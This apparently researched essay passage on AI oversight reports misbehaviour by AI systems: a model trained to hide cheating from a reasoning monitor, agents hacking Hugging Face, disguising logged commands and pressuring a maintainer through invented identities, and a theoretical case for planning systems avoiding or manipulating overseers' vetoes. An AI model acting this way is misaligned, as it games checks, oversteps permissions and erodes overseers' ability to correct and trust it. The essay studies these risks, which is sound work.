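[log P(answer, given its own reasoning) − log (average P(answer, given each chain of thought in the group))] ÷ length of answer

P is the probability the model itself assigns to the answer. The reward is high when a chain of thought makes its own answer much more predictable than other chains of thought do, so vague reasoning that could have led to many different answers gets a low reward. A model could also score well by inventing a private code, in which an innocent phrase stands for a particular answer. The full method therefore limits how far the answers that follow a given chain of thought may differ from the original model's.

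Anwar and colleagues tried this on the model that had learned to hide its cheating. The last column of the table shows the rate of cheating multiplied by the share the monitor missed.

| Version of the model | Problems it cheated on | Problems it truly solved | Monitor's catch rate | Monitor's false-alarm rate | Undetected cheating, per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | about 85 |
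| Further trained, reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | about 5 |
| Further trained, reward and limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | about 17 |

With the full method, undetected cheating fell from about 85 problems in 100 to about 17, mostly because the model cheated less rather than because the monitor caught more. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating. These results come from one small model on short programming problems, but they show that a developer can sometimes repair the damage from a penalty and that a blanket rule against training on reasoning is too simple.

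### Does a veto give a system a reason to avoid it?

The process described so far requires no foresight from the model, because training does the selecting. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes a theoretical argument about systems that plan ahead. Suppose a system expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody intervenes and none if someone does, and it puts the chance of intervention at 10%. Its expected result is 90 units. Cutting the chance to 5% would raise that to 95, so the system would give up to five units to do it, whether its goal was to sell shoes or cure malaria.

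The system could reduce the chance of a veto by removing the people who hold it, obeying them, making itself indispensable or influencing them. Clark argues that the choice depends on how much each option would set back the system's goal. A goal of promoting human welfare would rule out killing everyone but not manipulating a few overseers. If ten people out of eight billion hold the veto and the system adds up everyone's welfare, ruining all ten lives would reduce the total by only about a billionth.

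The argument assumes that the system behaves as if it were maximising the expected achievement of one consistent goal, and that it must keep running to achieve that goal. It also assumes that the system can weaken the veto without setting back that goal too much. Finally, the system must treat its goal as settled and believe that it can learn nothing useful from an override about the goal or its own mistakes.

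That last assumption is the easiest to question. Suppose 90% of a system's plans would gain 100 units, the other 10% would lose 200, and the system can't tell which are which. Without oversight, the expected gain is 70 units per plan. A reviewer who vetoes 60% of the bad plans and 5% of the good ones raises that to 77.5, so the system does better if it doesn't interfere with her veto. Clark accepts that systems uncertain about their objectives can prefer to defer, under certain conditions. In this example, though, her veto lowers the expected gain if she blocks more than about 13% of the good plans, which would give even a system that doubts its own judgment a reason to avoid her review.

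It is unclear whether real models fit the other assumptions. Clark concedes that nobody knows how common settled goals are, or whether leading models represent being shut down as a drawback. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that randomly chosen desires would produce only biases towards such behaviour, and none towards self-preservation. Clark replies that a model with a goal that takes time to achieve has a reason to keep running, but grants that this argument shows the direction of the incentive and not its size.

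A system with the incentive would also need the ability to act on it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that when researchers told more than 13 models to control what they wrote in their reasoning, most succeeded less than 10% of the time. They could control their final answers far more often. This is some reassurance about deliberate concealment, but it may not last. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had much stronger control, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist.

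Even if Clark is right, the argument supports explanation-only oversight less than it seems to. A system that plans ahead would take into account its chance of being stopped, whatever formal powers its overseers have. If an auditor objects to 10% of its plans and the company follows 90% of the objections, that chance is 9%, compared with 10% under a veto. The incentive would disappear only if the company ignored every objection, in which case the auditor would not protect anyone.

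### Which findings should trigger action

The evidence supports keeping the verdicts of a monitor of written reasoning out of the training reward, but it doesn't rule out acting on them. A developer can still let the monitor block an action or call in a person while the model is in use. Rewards in training should come from checks that are hard to game, such as tests hidden from the model.

A developer can still act on a finding made during training by repairing the faulty test, stopping the run or going back to an earlier version of the model. Suppose 10% of candidate versions have a serious hidden fault, and a monitor flags 60% of those and 5% of the sound ones. If the developer discards every flagged version, about 4.5% of the remaining versions will be faulty. Discarding versions removes the faults the monitor finds, whereas a penalty may only train the model to hide them. But the developer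 can't use the same monitor to check the versions it has already passed, and needs a second monitor that wasn't used to select them.

That second monitor is the one to keep for measurement. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposes tests for tracking how informative a model's reasoning remains. In one type, researchers change part of a task in a way that affects the model's behaviour, then check whether a monitor can detect the effect from the model's reasoning. If a developer trained on the results, the tests would soon become unreliable and the developer would need new ones.

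Using a monitor only for measurement also has a drawback. If the monitor shows that a model cheats on a quarter of its tasks and the developer does nothing, users get a model that cheats. Korbak and colleagues therefore don't want an unconditional ban on training that shapes reasoning. They say a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a much better-behaved model.

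Chains of thought may soon reveal less even if developers avoid acting on what monitors find in them, which would reduce the benefit of holding back. Anwar and colleagues found that training a model to reason more briefly, which saves money, made its reasoning less complete. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

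Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity, including tools that translate it into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. If a developer penalised a model for what these monitors detected, the model might learn to hide that too. For now, they could be most useful for checking a sample of the cases that the reasoning monitor has passed. If they began to flag more of those cases, that would warn the developer that the written reasoning was leaving more out.

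## AI agents in use: approving, interrupting or reviewing afterwards

A monitor's warning may come too late if the model is already acting. An AI agent is a model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or make payments, often over hundreds of steps. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody relies on it, but an agent can delete a database before anyone has read its reasoning. Oversight of agents therefore depends heavily on when a person can object and what they can still fix by then.

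Suppose the bank asks an agent to tidy up its loan records, and one of the agent's commands would delete the entries showing which debts borrowers have repaid. The table shows what an employee could still save under each of five designs now in use.

| Design | When the employee can act | What she can still save |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Before the command runs | Every record, if she spots the problem in the request |
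| Approval only for consequential actions | Before the command runs, if the bank's list includes deletions | Every record, or only those in a backup if the list leaves deletions out |
| Right to interrupt | While the command runs | Records the agent hasn't reached, plus any in a backup |
| Automatic reviewer that can block | After a block or a miss | Every record after a block, only those in a backup after a miss |
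| Logs examined later | After the agent has finished | Only the records in a backup |

Even a complete backup won't recall the refusal letters that the bank sent out while the records were missing.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, began with the strictest design. By default it asked the user to approve every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic found that this led to "approval fatigue", which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

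Asking a person to approve only consequential actions should help, if someone can identify those actions in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones, few enough for even a busy person to review properly. But Claude classified the actions, and it couldn't always tell real ones from tests. Actions that are harmless individually can also be harmful together, as when an agent with permission to open a customer's file opens every customer's file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists limiting this kind of aggregation among the main unsolved problems.

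A right to interrupt is more useful if it includes milder options than an emergency stop. An employee who can only shut the agent down may hesitate to do so over a small mistake. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes interventions that pause a process, take over part of it, or reject a single decision, after which the system carries on. Herrmann adds that if people have to step in routinely, the organisation should replace or reconfigure the system.

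In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic reviewer the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans. An AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, which might have been impossible to undo because strangers could have copied the report.

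### How people use the controls

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all of them because most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

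Adding the testers' decisions to the automatic reviewer's would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, because the testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed.

Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in showing that it needs fewer interruptions. The testers were not protecting their own work, so they may have been less careful than developers who are. The article also doesn't report how many safe commands the reviewer blocked, although the false-alarm rate determined whether the loan reviewer's overrides did any good. Mistaken blocks usually do little harm in programming, but they do more when an agent is making an urgent payment.

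Data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The programmer Simon Willison agrees that automatic review is better than constant requests, but points out that the review still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Repeated attempts would again help the agent. If the misses are independent, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of three dangerous commands gets through. After three blocks the decision goes to the user, who belongs to the group that caught 13.6%. She may do better, since she will have seen few requests and the blocks are a warning.

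People scrutinise plans much more than commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, because the user may just want something else. But the agent may lack information about what the user wants, and in the lending experiments people did best when they had information the model lacked. A single technical command gives the user much less opportunity to apply that information.

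People supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. New users let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the user's message until Claude stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving individual actions to watching and stepping in when needed.

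That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. Users interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions users noticed in time.

By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Like the doctors who chose a different antibiotic to avoid the pharmacist, these users found ways around a formally strict approval requirement.

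Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. The approval figures support not requiring approval for every action, but effective monitoring and intervention are harder to achieve than they sound. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where an outsider would find a mistake hardest to spot.

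### Do agents wear out their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to supervise it while trying to finish her own task. The agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that a program is correct because it passes its tests. She also does less of the work herself, so she loses practice in the skills she needs to recognise a bad step.

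Training could make this worse. If developers train an agent using approvals as a sign of success, it may learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, because tired people approve those. The overseer would then be like the weak judge whose approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

The argument combines fatigue with loss of skill, but the evidence is stronger for fatigue. The testers' fall from 17% to 5% within a session is good evidence of fatigue, which a break might cure. Skill loss takes longer, and some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for it comes from people's own reports or from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. They describe the training loop as a potential one. Experienced users also interrupt at a higher rate, which fits poorly with a general loss of vigilance but doesn't rule it out. Researchers could test for skill loss directly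 by asking developers to find errors in recorded agent sessions before and after a year of heavy use, and comparing them with developers who kept writing most of their own code.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, whereas a search engine returns results for her to judge. This is their answer to the possible objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines.

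Some of their remedies are for the companies that build agents. Before a risky step, the software could ask the user to record her own view or to say what evidence would change her mind. It could also present related actions as one batch and automate checks that need no judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors and rest or retrain anyone who misses them.

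Mitchell and colleagues also want the overseer to be someone who doesn't benefit from approving the output. That would rule out the usual arrangement for coding agents, in which the user both wants the work done and checks it. They acknowledge that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike software that slows them down.

These remedies don't require a return to approving every command. Batches and automated checks would reduce the number of requests, as Anthropic's reviewer does. Mitchell and colleagues add that somebody should use the time saved to examine the decisions that need judgement, which won't happen if the employer gives each person more agents to run.

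### Records as well as blocks

Blocking an agent does not help someone its actions have already harmed. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. In their review of 89 sources, they find few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks an agent to pay her electricity bill. The agent passes the job to a second agent, which reads an email containing a hidden instruction and sends the money to a fraudster. The second agent has valid credentials, so the bank's system lets the payment through. To dispute it, the customer has to show what she asked for, which agent acted, and that the instruction came from the email. If the bank has kept only a list of payments, it could reply that her own agent authorised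 this one.

She would also need a record to challenge a mistaken block, because without one she couldn't tell which rule had stopped her payment. But a record won't recover money the fraudster has already moved, so Surapani and colleagues want a check at the moment an agent uses a tool as well as an account of it afterwards.

The records also have to be accurate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. The falsification was small in scale, but an operator that relies on logs should keep them where the agent can't alter them.

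### A maintainer's refusal

That same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to an open-source software project. It used invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

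Outsiders can suggest changes to such a project, but the changes take effect only if a maintainer accepts them. The refusal therefore kept the agent's code out, however hard the agent pressed. AISI's own monitoring worked more like an audit, detecting unusual traffic on 28 July, about three days after the unauthorised behaviour began. AISI then shut everything down within roughly an hour. If the maintainer had accepted the code in the meantime, people might have installed it before anyone at AISI knew about it.

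AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, through human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. One refusal isn't enough to estimate how often people catch such attempts, and successful attempts elsewhere would be less likely to be discovered. The maintainer had two advantages over Anthropic's testers: a real project to protect and no need for the agent's work to finish a task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend roughly this separation of roles.

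The test conditions were also unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions while a test is running.

### Evaluators who report and a power to block training

Outside evaluators of AI companies mostly investigate and publish. After the attack on Hugging Face, two people from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They established that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 had joined the attack. But METR had no power to make OpenAI change anything. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine, excluded its planned remedies from the investigation, and could remove non-public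 information from the report.

METR did have some influence. It could state publicly whether the redactions had removed anything important, and it said they hadn't, apart from those it noted. When METR pointed out gaps in the data it had received, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied more. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says METR's assessment informed the company's own analysis.

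All of this depended on OpenAI's consent. METR admits it knew the investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. Appeals Centre Europe has a similar problem when it needs a platform to send it the disputed post.

METR's report also appeared more than six weeks after the attack. A veto could have helped only if somebody had noticed the attack in time. OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's discovery came a week or more after the first problematic behaviour.

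Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in the companies, and would limit how fast AI systems can help build their successors. He rejects a general pause. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises a report by the news site Axios, says Amodei suggested that government be able to block training or releases, and that a new model wait 60 to 90 days before helping to develop the next.

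In June, by contrast, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported a proposal for government power to block dangerous deployments. Including training matters because, according to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype it never intended to release, so a power over public releases would not have covered it.

An evaluator can report what a model has done, but a government that blocks training has to predict what a model would do. The government may never learn whether its prediction was right, just as a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. But a mistaken block causes only some delay if the government lifts it, while the harm from a dangerous model may be impossible to undo. This favours blocking when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, and reporting when the company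 can still repair the damage.

Companies might also show less to an evaluator who could stop a training run, just as the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model may tell a powerful superior less. An evaluator with blocking power would therefore also need a legal right to evidence, and embedded evaluators could help provide that evidence. The waiting period is more modest and would give outsiders time to report before a new model influences the next one. Anthropic already has a 14-day waiting period internally, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026), but it could abandon the rule because it is self-imposed.

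David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. He had made an earlier version of the objection in October, when he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill, which would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

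Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, as Constantin reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Liability is binding, but a court orders the developer to pay after the harm has happened. The prospect of paying may make a company careful, but liability protects less against harm that nobody can trace to a developer or that costs more than the developer owns.

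Industry agreement is weak evidence against the capture objection, because leading companies might well agree on rules that held back their competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. A higher threshold would meet part of the objection, since Sacks also wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. But the government would still have to decide whose advice to take on which training runs are dangerous, and the companies know their own models best. METR depends on those companies too, but other researchers could still criticise a METR report that the companies had influenced, whereas a regulator with the power to block training could, under their influence, stop a competitor's model.
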